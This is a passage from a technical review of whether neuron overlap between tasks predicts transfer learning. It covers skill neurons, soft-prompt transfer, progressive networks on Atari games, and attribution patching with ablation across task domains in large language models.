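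Redundancy could explain this improvement, but so could ordinary noise, since a measurement that varies from run to run usually predicts better once several runs are combined. The researchers didn't combine runs for vector similarity. Vector similarity doesn't use neurons, yet it also predicted transfer less well in RoBERTa-large than in RoBERTa-base, and less well in T5-XXL than in either smaller T5. Redundant neurons are therefore probably not the only reason prediction was worse in the larger models.

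### Skill neurons

ON counts every active neuron, including many that may have nothing to do with the task. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, looked for the neurons whose activations predict the right answer. For a task with two answers, such as judging reviews as positive or negative, their method has four steps:

1. Train a soft prompt for the task.
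2. Find each neuron's average activation at each of the prompt's vectors, over all the training examples.
3. Treat an activation above that average as a vote for "positive" and one below it as a vote for "negative", and measure how often the votes are right on new examples. A neuron that is right 10% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, so both score 90%.
4. Keep the neuron's best score across the prompt's vectors, and average this over five prompts trained from different seeds.

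The neurons with the highest scores are the skill neurons. In RoBERTa-base, the best single neuron classified the sentiment of sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews, with 91.6% accuracy. The whole model with its prompt reached 91.8%.

The best of tens of thousands of neurons will look informative even if none of them are. To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues repeated the search with random prompts. The best neuron reached 52.8% in a network with random weights and 78.1% in the pretrained network. So selection explains little of the result, and pretraining made these neurons informative about sentiment before any prompt was trained. Few studies of overlap make this comparison with an untrained network.

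The model also uses these neurons, since adding random noise to a task's skill neurons lowered accuracy much more than adding it to randomly chosen neurons. On a tweet sentiment task, adding noise to the skill neurons of the two film-review tasks lowered accuracy more than adding it to the skill neurons of other types of task.

Finally, they recalculated ON using only the 20% of neurons that scored highest for the target task, and the average correlation with zero-shot transfer rose from 0.53 to 0.71. This is a large rise, but with seven tasks, each target had only six others to rank, and swapping two neighbours in such a ranking changes the correlation by about 0.06. The choice of tasks also affects the correlation, which was 0.648 for the unrestricted score in the same model on Su and colleagues' 13 tasks.

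Another advantage of the restriction is that the score can differ by direction. Suppose a source task uses 400 neurons and a target task uses 100 of those. The source uses all of the target's neurons, but the target uses only a quarter of the source's. The original ON is 100/√(400 × 100), or 0.5, in both directions. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) argues for directional measures because a source task is useful mainly if it covers the mechanisms that matter for the target.

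### Skill neurons on altered text

Neurons that predict the answer on one set of examples may not on another. Ackermann and Ohmer (2023) tested this in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning* using adversarial data, in which small changes such as typos or synonyms keep a sentence's meaning but tend to make models misclassify it. For three tasks, they scored the neurons on ordinary and altered text and correlated the two rankings.

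The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.84 in T5-base and between −0.01 and 0.07 in RoBERTa-base. T5 was also more accurate on two of the three altered tasks, scoring 59.2% to RoBERTa's 37.2% on paraphrased questions and 60.1% to 45.1% on inference. Setting the skill neurons from ordinary text to zero reduced T5's accuracy on these two tasks more than zeroing random neurons did, but this was not the case for RoBERTa. The researchers suggest that a model may resist such alterations better if it keeps activating the relevant skill neurons.

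The third task, sentiment, doesn't fit this explanation. T5's two rankings were strongly correlated there too, but its accuracy fell from 94.0% to 45.4%, about the same as RoBERTa's 45.3%. The result for paraphrased questions is also weaker than it looks, because always giving the more common answer would score 59%.

Two other differences between the models could explain part of the contrast. The altered text was designed to fool models from RoBERTa's family, so T5 had an easier test. T5 also leaves many neurons inactive on almost any input. These neurons rank low on both kinds of text, which raises the correlation between the rankings. The contrast remained after Ackermann and Ohmer adjusted for T5's generally higher correlations.

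### Transfer between dissimilar tasks

In *SPoT*, Vu, Lester and colleagues (2021) used a source prompt only as the starting point for further training. They measured the transfer gain over a prompt trained on the target task from scratch. They tested all 160 pairs of 16 source tasks and 10 target tasks, running each pair three times on T5-base.

Some of the largest gains were between similar tasks. Starting from a prompt for MNLI reduced the error on CB, another inference task, by 58.9%. But there were also gains between tasks that seem to have little in common. Starting from a prompt for ReCoRD, a question-answering task, reduced the error by 20.0% on WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to. A prompt for another question-answering task helped with paraphrase detection, and a prompt for a sentence-similarity task helped with distinguishing the senses of a word.

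This is consistent with the poor zero-shot transfer between types, because a prompt that fails on a new task without further training can still be a good place to start training. Good zero-shot performance also doesn't guarantee a gain after training. When Su and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large prompts further, they always started from the source prompt with the best zero-shot performance on the target task. Accuracy rose on seven of the 13 tasks, stayed the same on three and fell on three. They tested ON only against zero-shot performance, so even a perfect correlation would not have shown that ON predicts the gain from further training.

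Vu and colleagues tested whether the similarity of two prompts' vectors predicts the gain from transfer, though they did not record neurons. The correlation was clearly positive for four of the ten target tasks and weaker for the other six. Transfer from MNLI reduced the error on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 19.0%, although the two prompts had a similarity of only 0.4. They suggest that the amount of source data and the difficulty of the source task may also affect the gain.

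Some of the benefit may be unrelated to the source task's skill. Starting from a prompt trained on C4, the web text that T5 had already seen in pretraining, raised the average score on the SuperGLUE benchmark from 66.6 to 67.7. A prompt trained on MNLI raised it to 72.6, so most of that gain must come from something more specific.

### Tests in more recent models

Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, linked overlap to transfer in two models with about 7 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on each task and trained only a share of the top-ranked ones. As they increased the share, the models generally did better on tasks they hadn't been trained on, and the neurons for the training and test tasks also overlapped more.

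But the Jaccard overlap of random sets also rises with their size, from about 5% when each contains 10% of all neurons to about 33% when each contains 50%. Training more neurons also gives the model more capacity to learn, which alone could improve its performance on other tasks. Separating these explanations would require varying the overlap while keeping the number of trained neurons fixed. Leng and Xiong themselves write that overlap doesn't determine generalisation.

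The most practical test so far uses overlap to choose training data. In *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), researchers ran web documents through an existing language model and recorded the 0.3% of neurons in each layer with the largest values. They defined a neuron as a column of a weight matrix and used its value before the gate. They did the same for examples of a target task and ranked the documents by how many of the recorded neurons they shared with the examples. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch on the top-ranked fifth of the documents.

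Averaged over six benchmarks, the new models scored 49.8%, compared with 44.9% for a model trained on the same amount of randomly chosen text. Choosing documents by the similarity of their embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text, gave 48.8%. Overlap was therefore a useful guide, but it scored only about one point higher than embedding similarity, which doesn't measure individual neurons.

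Two of the study's findings are the reverse of what Su and colleagues found. Larger models were better at choosing documents, whereas ON became less accurate as models grew. Using only the last layer lowered the average by 4.1 points, whereas ON worked best in the top layers. The methods differ in too many ways to say why, but keeping only the strongest neurons may remove much of the noise that affects ON in large models.

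Le (2026), in *Support or Magnitude?*, had less success using activations to choose examples for fine-tuning. Le compared six ways of picking 30,000 examples from a pool of about 100,000, using three small models and five benchmarks. Random choice had an average rank of 2.73, where 1 is best. Selecting examples whose activations match those of the target task had an average rank of 3.40, and a method based on how often neurons are active had 3.60. The ranks exaggerate the differences in accuracy, many of which were under a point. The pool was also an existing collection of instruction data, which probably left less to gain from careful selection than unfiltered web text would.

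In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found transfer with no neuron overlap. They repeated the *H-Neurons* experiment on Gemma 3 4B with three sets of questions. For each set, they trained a classifier to detect false answers from a few neurons, then tested it on the other two sets. The table gives its AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a random false answer as more likely to be false than a random correct one. Guessing would give 0.5.

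| Trained on | Tested on | Neurons shared | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | BioASQ | 4 | 0.868 |
| BioASQ | TriviaQA | 4 | 0.626 |
| TriviaQA | NQ-Open | 1 | 0.721 |
| NQ-Open | TriviaQA | 1 | 0.684 |
| BioASQ | NQ-Open | 0 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | BioASQ | 0 | 0.809 |

Overlap doesn't predict transfer here. The second-best result is for a pair with no neurons in common, and the worst is for a pair that shares four. Transfer between TriviaQA and BioASQ also depends on direction, with an AUROC of 0.868 one way and 0.626 the other, even though the overlap is the same.

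Redundancy is a likely reason that classifiers can transfer without sharing neurons. A classifier trained to use few neurons tends to keep only one of several that carry nearly the same signal, so two classifiers can pick different neurons from the same group. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues examined, 19 were closely correlated with a neuron the classifier hadn't chosen. But the transfer was only partial. Both classifiers ranked answers better than chance, but their cutoffs between true and false carried over badly, and their balanced accuracies were only 0.500 and 0.540.

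Results from multilingual models give more support to overlap as a predictor of transfer. For example, *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) found that higher neuron overlap was associated with less disruption of second-language performance. Han and colleagues computed overlap scores for 46 tasks but did not measure transfer, so their scores can't show whether overlap predicts it.

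### From prediction to cause

A similarity measure can help someone choose a source task even if it is often wrong and nobody knows whether the similarity causes the transfer. For the ten target tasks in *SPoT*, training from scratch gave an average score of 74.7, and using the best of 48 source prompts for each task gave 80.7. Using only the source prompt with the most similar vectors gave 76.7, a third of the possible improvement. Trying the nine most similar prompts and keeping the best gave about 80% of it.

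In the study of web documents, the shared neurons predicted the gain but can't have caused it. The researchers measured overlap in an existing model, then trained a different model from random weights, so the network that improved didn't contain those neurons. Overlap presumably predicted the gain because documents that activate the same neurons as the target examples resemble them in content or in the skills they require, and a new model can learn from that resemblance with its own neurons.

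Neuron overlap and transfer measured in the same network could be correlated even if the shared neurons don't contribute to the transfer. Two sentiment tasks, for example, have similar texts, answers and prompts, and any of these similarities could produce both high overlap and good transfer.

With soft prompts, one can test fairly directly whether transfer depends on the shared neurons. One can run a source prompt that works on the target task on target examples, but give the shared neurons the activations they would have under a random prompt. If accuracy drops most of the way to the random prompt's level, and drops much less after the same change to an equal number of active but unshared neurons, the source prompt works largely through the shared neurons. A small drop would be harder to interpret, because redundant neurons might have compensated.

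## Measuring reliance on old features in progressive networks

After fine-tuning, it is hard to tell which task gave a neuron its function. *Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem by freezing the source network and adding a new network that can use its activations. Because the old features stay fixed and separate, the researchers can measure how much the new network relies on them for the target task.

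### Columns and lateral connections

Rusu and colleagues call each of these networks a column. They train column 1 on the source task and freeze its weights, then add column 2 with random weights and train it on the target task. Each layer of column 2 receives the activations of the layer below it in its own column and, through "lateral connections", those of the corresponding layer in column 1. In general, layer i of column k computes

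h(i, k) = f( W(i, k) · h(i−1, k) + Σ U(i, k, j) · h(i−1, j) )

Here h is a layer's activations, f replaces negative numbers with zero, and the sum runs over all earlier columns j. Training on the target task adjusts W, the weights within the new column, and U, the weights on the lateral connections. If training brings U to zero, the new column works like an ordinary network trained from scratch. If training brings W to zero in some layer, that layer depends entirely on old features. In practice, each lateral connection also contains an adapter, a small trainable network that compresses and rescales the old activations.

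Progressive networks were designed mainly to avoid forgetting old tasks, but their design also helps explain transfer. Training on the target task doesn't change the function that a neuron in column 1 computes, so that function must come from source training or from the neuron's random starting weights.

### Two measures of reliance

The tasks in this study are video games. At each step, the network's policy, π, assigns a probability to every action, and training adjusts the policy to earn a higher score.

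To compute the Average Perturbation Sensitivity (APS), Rusu and colleagues add random noise to one layer of one column while the network plays the target game. They scale the noise to each neuron's usual variation, so that a neuron with large activations doesn't look robust merely because of its scale. They then find the noise variance σ² at which the average score over ten games falls by half. A column that tolerates little noise must matter a lot, so its APS is its share of the inverse variances:

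APS of column k = (1/σₖ²) / Σⱼ (1/σⱼ²)

This takes many games for every layer and column. The Average Fisher Sensitivity (AFS) is a faster estimate that, like attribution patching, needs only gradients. For each activation ĥ, normalised so that different neurons are comparable, the researchers compute

F = E[ (∂ log π(a) / ∂ĥ)² ]

Here a is the chosen action, and E is the average over the situations and actions that occur when the trained network plays the target game. Without the square, the average would be zero for every neuron, because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1. A small change can raise some probabilities only by lowering others, so the effects cancel.

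Adding up F over a column's neurons in a layer, then dividing by the total for all columns, gives the column's AFS for that layer. (The published formula divides neuron by neuron, which would pair neuron 5 in one column with the unrelated neuron 5 in another. Shares of the layer's total are the more sensible reading.)

The two measures should agree when the noise is small. Changing one activation by δ shifts the policy by about ½Fδ² in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Independent noise of variance σ² on every neuron in a layer therefore shifts it by about ½σ²ΣF on average. If the score halves once the policy has shifted by c, then 1/σ² = ΣF/(2c). Because 2c is the same for every column, it cancels, and the APS equals the AFS. Halving a score usually takes a large change, so the approximation could easily fail, but Rusu and colleagues found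 that both measures gave very similar results on versions of the game Pong.

For example, take a layer with one neuron in each of two columns. Suppose the score halves when noise of variance 0.5 is added to the old column, or when noise of variance 2 is added to the new one. The inverse variances are 2 and 0.5, so the old column's APS is 2/2.5, or 80%. Suppose also that at two moments in the game the gradients are 0.6 and −0.6 for the old neuron, and 0.3 and −0.3 for the new one. The mean squared gradients are 0.36 and 0.09, so the old column's AFS is 0.36/0.45, also 80%. The AFS would still be 80% if all four gradients were ten times smaller and the policy hardly responded to either neuron, because it measures only each column's share of the total.

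### Which layers carried over in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Rusu and colleagues made versions of the game with a flipped or rescaled image, a different background colour, or added noise. They trained a first column on one version, then a second column on another.

When the second column learned a horizontally flipped Pong, the network still relied on the old column's two convolutional layers, which process the image. Flipping the image changed the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which the fully connected layer above uses, so the network had to relearn most of that layer. When the second column learned the rescaled version, the network reused the first convolutional layer but needed new features in the second.

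For the two-column networks, reusing the original Pong network's first layer meant reusing one of its eight filters, the only one the original network effectively used. That filter could detect both the ball's motion and the paddle's position, which was apparently enough for the original, flipped and rescaled games.

Reliance also depended on the order of the tasks. A network trained on noisy Pong and then ordinary Pong reused all of its visual layers, whereas one trained in the reverse order learned some new first-layer features, probably because the old filter didn't work well on noisy input. A symmetric overlap score, such as the original ON, can't capture this difference.

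### The untrained column

A second column might do better than a single network simply because it has more features to draw on, regardless of what the first column has learned. To test this, Rusu and colleagues froze the first column of some networks at its initial random weights.

Each transfer score in the table is the area under a network's learning curve on the target game, as a percentage of the area for a single column trained only on that game. A score above 100 means positive transfer. The first number is the mean over tasks and the second is the median. Labyrinth is a set of three-dimensional maze games.

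| Network | Pong versions | Atari games | Labyrinth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, only output layer retrained | 35 / 7 | 41 / 21 | 88 / 85 |
| Pretrained, all layers fine-tuned | 181 / 160 | 133 / 110 | 235 / 112 |
| Two columns, first one random | 134 / 131 | 96 / 95 | 185 / 108 |
| Two columns, first one trained | 209 / 169 | 132 / 112 | 491 / 115 |

On the Pong versions, the mean gain was 34 points with an untrained column, whose weights were random, and 109 points with a trained one. So about a third of the gain didn't require knowledge of the source task, or nearly half if medians are used. This part may come from the trainable weights that the adapters add, and even random filters may pass on useful information about the image. The other 75 points depend on source training, but some of them may come from differences in weight statistics between trained and random columns rather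 than from learned features.

On the Atari games, the untrained column slightly lowered the score, so extra features alone don't explain that gain. In Labyrinth, the mean of 491 comes from a few very large gains, and the medians for trained and untrained columns differ by only 7 points.

Random features helped with Pong as a supplement, because the second column could still learn its own features. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miahi and colleagues, 2022) tested agents that had to rely entirely on a frozen random network in a maze task. They did much worse than agents trained from scratch.

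Rusu and colleagues don't report the AFS of the untrained columns, which would have given a baseline for reliance. If a network typically gets 30% of its sensitivity from a random column, then 30% from a trained column is no evidence that the network uses anything learned on the source task.

### Heavy reliance and negative transfer in Atari games

Rusu and colleagues next trained columns on three Atari games (Pong, River Raid and Seaquest) and measured transfer to 12 others, most of which look and play quite differently from those three. Progressive networks had positive transfer on eight of the 12 and negative transfer on two. Ordinary fine-tuning had positive transfer on only five.

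*Progressive Neural Networks* examined 72 three-column networks, each with two columns trained on source games and one on a target game, to find out what distinguished good transfer from bad. For each network, it averaged the new column's average Fisher sensitivity (AFS) over the three convolutional layers. A low average means that the network relied mostly on old visual features, and a high one that it relied mostly on new ones.

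The best transfer came from networks that combined old and new features. When transfer was most negative, the network depended completely on the old columns' visual layers and had learned no new visual features. A network's reuse of old features therefore doesn't show that they are good for the new task.

Rusu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is an optimisation problem, in which old features let training settle quickly on a poor solution that small adjustments can't improve. The second is a lack of exploration. If old features are good enough for a mediocre strategy, such as staying in one corner and shooting, the agent may never try the moves it needs to learn a better one.

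Complete reliance on old features could also be a result of failed learning rather than its cause. If training went badly for some unrelated reason, the new column's filters would stay close to their random starting values, and the policy would have little to depend on except the old features. AFS was measured after training. Measuring it early in training, before the scores diverge, would help distinguish the two explanations.

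Experiments that force a network to rely on old features avoid this ambiguity. The pretrained networks in the table that could retrain only their output layer had mean scores of 35 on Pong and 41 on Atari, far below those of networks trained from scratch. But they also had much less freedom to learn than a progressive network, which might explain their low scores.

In *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, Tyo and Lipton (2020) moved the first two or four layers of a trained five-layer Atari agent into a new agent and either froze or fine-tuned them. On River Raid, all six agents with frozen layers did worse than an agent trained from scratch. They count negative transfer in only two of the six fine-tuned agents, although they also write that the agent trained from scratch beat all six.

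None of the agents with four frozen layers learned to play River Raid usefully, even when those layers came from an agent that had mastered the game. That agent had played well using the same features and one output layer, so the features must have been sufficient. The new agent only had to relearn the output layer but failed, which a difficulty with optimisation or exploration could explain. On another game, Krull, frozen layers from a Krull agent sped up learning and raised the final score, so forcing an agent to rely on old features isn't always harmful.

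### Why reliance is not benefit

Suppose a network trained from scratch scores 100 on a game, while a progressive network scores 80. Adding noise to the progressive network's old column cuts its score to 40. The progressive network depends on the old features, even though the network trained from scratch scores higher. APS compares the progressive network with a damaged copy of itself, whereas the transfer gain compares it with the network trained from scratch.

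AFS measures benefit less directly than a change in score does, because it measures changes in the policy. Squaring the gradient also removes its sign, so a feature that pushes the agent towards bad moves can have as high an AFS as one that pushes it towards good ones.

Low reliance doesn't rule out a benefit either. Old features might help a network learn quickly at the start, until the new column develops better ones. The transfer score covers the whole learning curve, so it would include this early gain. But AFS describes the trained network, and could be close to zero for the old column.

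The maze experiments by Wang, Miahi and colleagues show that how much a network relies on old features can reveal little about how much it benefits from them. They trained agents to reach one goal, froze the layers that process the image, and trained new upper layers to reach each of 173 goals. By design, every agent relied fully on the frozen layers. With standard neurons, many of these agents learned faster than agents trained from scratch when the new goal was similar to the old one, and much more slowly when it was dissimilar.

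*On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks* (2021) attributes positive transfer in some Atari games to the dynamics of the target game rather than to the transferred features.

To test whether the gain in a progressive network relies on a single old layer, one could cut the lateral connections from that layer before training on the target task. If the gain disappears, and cutting the connections from an untrained column has no such effect, the gain depends on what that layer learned from the source task.

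### Later work on the same question

No later study appears to have repeated the analysis of the 72 Atari networks. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2017) ran the closest early test, in *PathNet*. Their network consists of many small modules, and an evolutionary search chooses which ones to use for each task. When they trained it to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, the number of modules that the second task reused did not correlate with how much faster the network learned it. They also tested the same Atari source and target games as Rusu and colleagues, but they kept the old modules permanently active and didn't report whether reuse correlated with transfer.

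More recent studies of progressive networks on Atari measure transfer without using sensitivity. They treat modes of a single game as separate tasks and score transfer on a scale where 0 means no gain over training from scratch and 1 is the maximum. In *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), progressive networks scored 0.10 on Space Invaders and 0.30 on Freeway, compared with 0.73 and 0.64 for fine-tuning. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap. Modes of one game have much in common, which probably favours fine-tuning more than the unrelated games used in 2016 did.

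*Self-Composing Policies* also includes a useful control for another measure of reliance, the attention weights its network uses to combine the outputs of old modules. When the researchers supplied five old modules that produced random outputs, the network gave them all equal attention, but its final decisions came entirely from its newly trained part. Someone reading only the attention weights would have wrongly concluded that the network was using the random modules.

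Most other work uses Fisher information to measure the sensitivity of weights instead of activations. Elastic weight consolidation, a popular method for preventing forgetting, relies on Fisher information, which researchers often compute with crude approximations (van de Ven, 2025, *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*). *FGCARL* (2026) uses it to protect earlier knowledge in networks that outline structures in medical images. *Task2Vec* (2019) uses the Fisher information of a fixed network's weights to describe tasks and choose a pretrained network for a new one. These methods identify weights that a task is sensitive to, or tasks that resemble each other, but they don't test whether heavier reliance on old features leads to a larger gain.

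Two recent studies examine both how much a network relies on old features and whether those features help. *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) trained networks to reproduce a series of dynamical systems, sets of equations that describe how something changes over time. When the systems belonged to the same family, connections from old units improved the results, and the network appeared to use them more heavily. When the systems were unrelated, the connections gave no clear advantage.

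Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka (2026), in *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts*, trained progressive networks on 12 simulated robot-arm tasks. An ordinary progressive network succeeded 77.4% of the time on average, compared with 90.3% for separate networks trained from scratch. The whole deficit came from two tasks, on which the progressive network always failed and the separate networks succeeded 86.0% and 90.5% of the time. On the other ten tasks, the progressive network averaged 92.9%, slightly above the separate networks' 90.7%. Kushawaha and colleagues then added gates that can turn down each lateral connection, and made the connections smaller. Average success rose to 97.8%, but because they made both changes at once, the gates may not account for the whole gain.

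They also measured a "transfer share", the size of the signal from an old column divided by the total signal from all columns. In another experiment, new columns learned from demonstrations to pick up objects with other robot arms. For one arm picking up bread, 85% of the signal came from old columns, and the network outperformed one trained from scratch at every number of demonstrations tested. Heavy reliance on old columns accompanied positive transfer here, unlike in the worst Atari cases.

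This fits the exploration explanation, since an agent that copies demonstrations doesn't have to discover good moves for itself. But the robot tasks were also much more alike than the Atari games, which could equally explain the difference. The comparison has no untrained column, so some of the gain may come from the extra features alone. The transfer share also measures how large a signal is, not how sensitive the policy is to it, so a large signal that never varied would count as heavy reliance on old features. A proper retest would compute AFS for similar and dissimilar tasks, with and without demonstrations, and include untrained columns in every condition.

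## Disabling one task's neurons and testing other tasks

A large language model uses the same neurons to learn a huge number of tasks together, whereas a progressive network has a separate column for each task. Researchers can still pick the neurons that matter most for one task (the selection task), disable them, and measure how much worse the model does on another (the test task). If accuracy on the test task falls much further than when they disable other neurons, the two tasks probably depend on some of the same neurons.

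Several studies from 2026 ran this experiment or a similar one, with seemingly conflicting results. Some found mostly separate neurons for different kinds of task, while others found a small group of neurons that nearly every task depends on. Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers chose the neurons.

### Attribution patching

The largest of these studies, by Han and colleagues, covers models with 1.3 to 2.5 million neurons each. Their scoring method, which multiplies a neuron's change in activation by a gradient, is called attribution patching. For subject-verb agreement, it works like this:

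1. Write two inputs that differ slightly and have different answers. "The keys on the table" continues with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Both must have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on both inputs and record every neuron's activation at the last token, where the model predicts the next word.
3. Subtract the logit of "is" from the logit of "are". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities, so the difference measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer.
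4. Compute the gradient of this difference for each neuron. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the neurons.
5. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference between its two activations, and add up the products over all the task's pairs.

For a single pair, the score is

score = (a − a′) · ∂L/∂a

where a and a′ are the neuron's activations on the original and altered inputs, and L is the logit difference. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the "keys" sentence and 0.5 on the "key" sentence, and its gradient is 0.4. Its score is 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6. So if the neuron had its "key" activation while the model read the "keys" sentence, the preference for "are" should fall by about 0.6.

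The score stays positive if the two sentences swap places. The activation difference becomes negative, but so does the gradient, because "is" is now the right answer and the neuron makes that answer less likely. The scores of a neuron that detects plurals therefore add up to a high total over many pairs.

The estimate is linear, so if later layers stop responding halfway through the change in activation, an estimated effect of 0.6 might really be 0.3. To check the estimates, Han and colleagues replaced the activations of the top-scoring neurons and measured the effect on accuracy.

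### Forty-six tasks in six models

The 46 tasks fall into four domains. Eight test language, such as grammatical agreement and the plurals of made-up words. Twenty test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and simple computer code). Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The domains come from neuroscience, where each corresponds to a different network of brain regions, although many of the tasks haven't been checked against brain recordings.

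The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. For each task, the researchers used only problems on which the model got both versions right, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model).

They then tested each task's neurons on each of the other 45 tasks, for a total of 2,070 combinations. To test addition neurons on subtraction, for example, one runs the model on "132 − 129", whose answer is 3, but gives the addition neurons the activations they have on "130 − 129", whose answer is 1. If the model uses those neurons to tell the two subtraction problems apart, it may now answer 1.

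The table shows the average Jaccard overlap between tasks and the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after ablating neurons selected in each domain.

| Domain of the neurons | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, other domains | Accuracy drop, same domain | Accuracy drop, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
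| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All combinations | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

The pattern held in all six models. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by neuron overlap alone, the groups closely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance). They conclude that language models develop a modular organisation like that of the human brain.

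The overall drop of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 tasks and so accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations. If each domain counted equally, the average drop would be about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

### How much related tasks share

Both overall overlap figures are well above chance, but 12.9% is still a small overlap. If two tasks have 2,000 top neurons each, a 12.9% overlap means that they have about 457 in common, which is 23% of each set. Two related tasks typically share under a quarter of their top neurons, and two tasks from different domains share about 6%.

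Ablating one task's neurons greatly reduces performance on another task that shares few of them, possibly because the shared neurons are the most important ones. It is also possible that many of the other ablated neurons matter for the test task but rank just below its top 0.1%. Ablating only the first task's unshared neurons would help distinguish these explanations. If performance on the test task still dropped, the overlap score would be understating how much the two tasks depend on the same neurons.

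### Removing information or replacing it with the wrong information

The size of the drops also depends on which activations the researchers substitute for the neurons' original ones. Activations from the altered problem remove information about the right answer and also push the model towards the wrong one. Suppose the chosen neurons add 3 to the model's preference for the right answer, and the rest of the network adds 1. The same neurons contribute −3 on the altered problem and 0 on average. Setting them to their average activations leaves a preference of 1, so the model still answers correctly, but giving them their activations from the altered problem leaves −2, so it answers incorrectly.

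Han and colleagues compared these methods in Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the accuracy drop on tasks in the same domain, in points.

| Domain | Altered problem's values | Average values | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Physical | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

When the neurons were set to their average values, the drops were still three to 13 times larger within a domain than across domains, but they were only 2 to 8 points. Related tasks share neurons that can change the answer, but the model usually performs nearly as well without them, presumably because other neurons carry much of the same information. These smaller drops are a better guide to whether both tasks need the neurons.

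### GPT-2 and the wording of the problems

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary. Physical problems mention objects and materials, and social problems mention people and feelings, so the neurons for two tasks in the same domain might overlap because of shared words rather than shared reasoning.

To test this, Han and colleagues ran the same 46 tasks through GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and can't do most of them. It got both versions of a problem right 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3% on formal, 5% on physical and 9% on social reasoning tasks. The reasoning scores were below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions.

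In GPT-2, overlap was 2.7 times higher within domains than across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely significant. The problems alone therefore don't clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning.

GPT-2 has some weaknesses as a control. The top 0.1% of its neurons is only 37, so its overlap scores must be noisy. A model that barely distinguishes the two versions of a problem will also tend to have small activation differences, which give attribution patching little signal. And GPT-2 is worse than the large models at both representing meaning and reasoning. A closer comparison would be an early training checkpoint of a large model that represents the text's meaning well but still fails the problems.

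The second check compared neuron overlap with four measures of how similar the problems' wording is. Grouping the tasks by neuron overlap matched the domains with an index of 0.78, compared with 0.39 for sentence embeddings and 0.36, 0.12 and 0.04 for the other three measures. Tasks from the same domain still had higher neuron overlap after the researchers adjusted for wording. This effect was weakest when they adjusted for sentence embeddings (a coefficient of 0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other measures), so similarity in meaning probably explains a fair part of the overlap.

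Neither check rules out the possibility that tasks share neurons because their answers have the same form. All nine arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers. A neuron that promotes numbers in general would score zero, because it is equally active on both versions, but one that promotes numbers ending in 1 would not. That second neuron could contribute to addition, division and equations without taking part in the calculation. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share a template, with two solved examples before the question, and some of the social tasks have a similar layout. It would be useful to know whether those physical tasks share more neurons with the similarly formatted social tasks than with the rest.

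### What a contrast cannot detect

Attribution patching misses any neuron that has the same activation on both inputs. If a neuron's activation is 3.0 for both "keys" and "key", its score is zero, whatever its gradient. The neuron may still be essential, perhaps because it signals that a verb comes next or that the prompt calls for a short answer. Such neurons are the most likely to serve many tasks.

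The ablation also can't detect a neuron whose activation stays constant. Replacing an activation of 3.0 with 3.0 changes nothing, so the experiment would show no damage even if the neuron were in the set. The low figures between domains (3.0% overlap and a 2.5-point drop) therefore apply only to neurons that help distinguish one answer from another. The domains could still share many neurons whose activations stay at the same level throughout.

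### Neurons that every task depends on

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the right answer's probability with respect to that activation. This estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero, so a neuron can score high even if its activation never varies. For example, a neuron with an activation of 3.0 and a gradient of 0.4 scores 1.2.

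The study covers seven models, with roughly 4 to 20 billion parameters each, and seven tasks: Chinese, American and Swiss law, school mathematics, medicine, everyday physics, and translation. For each task, the researchers set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero. They count units in the attention layers as neurons, and in some models these units make up many of the top-ranked neurons.

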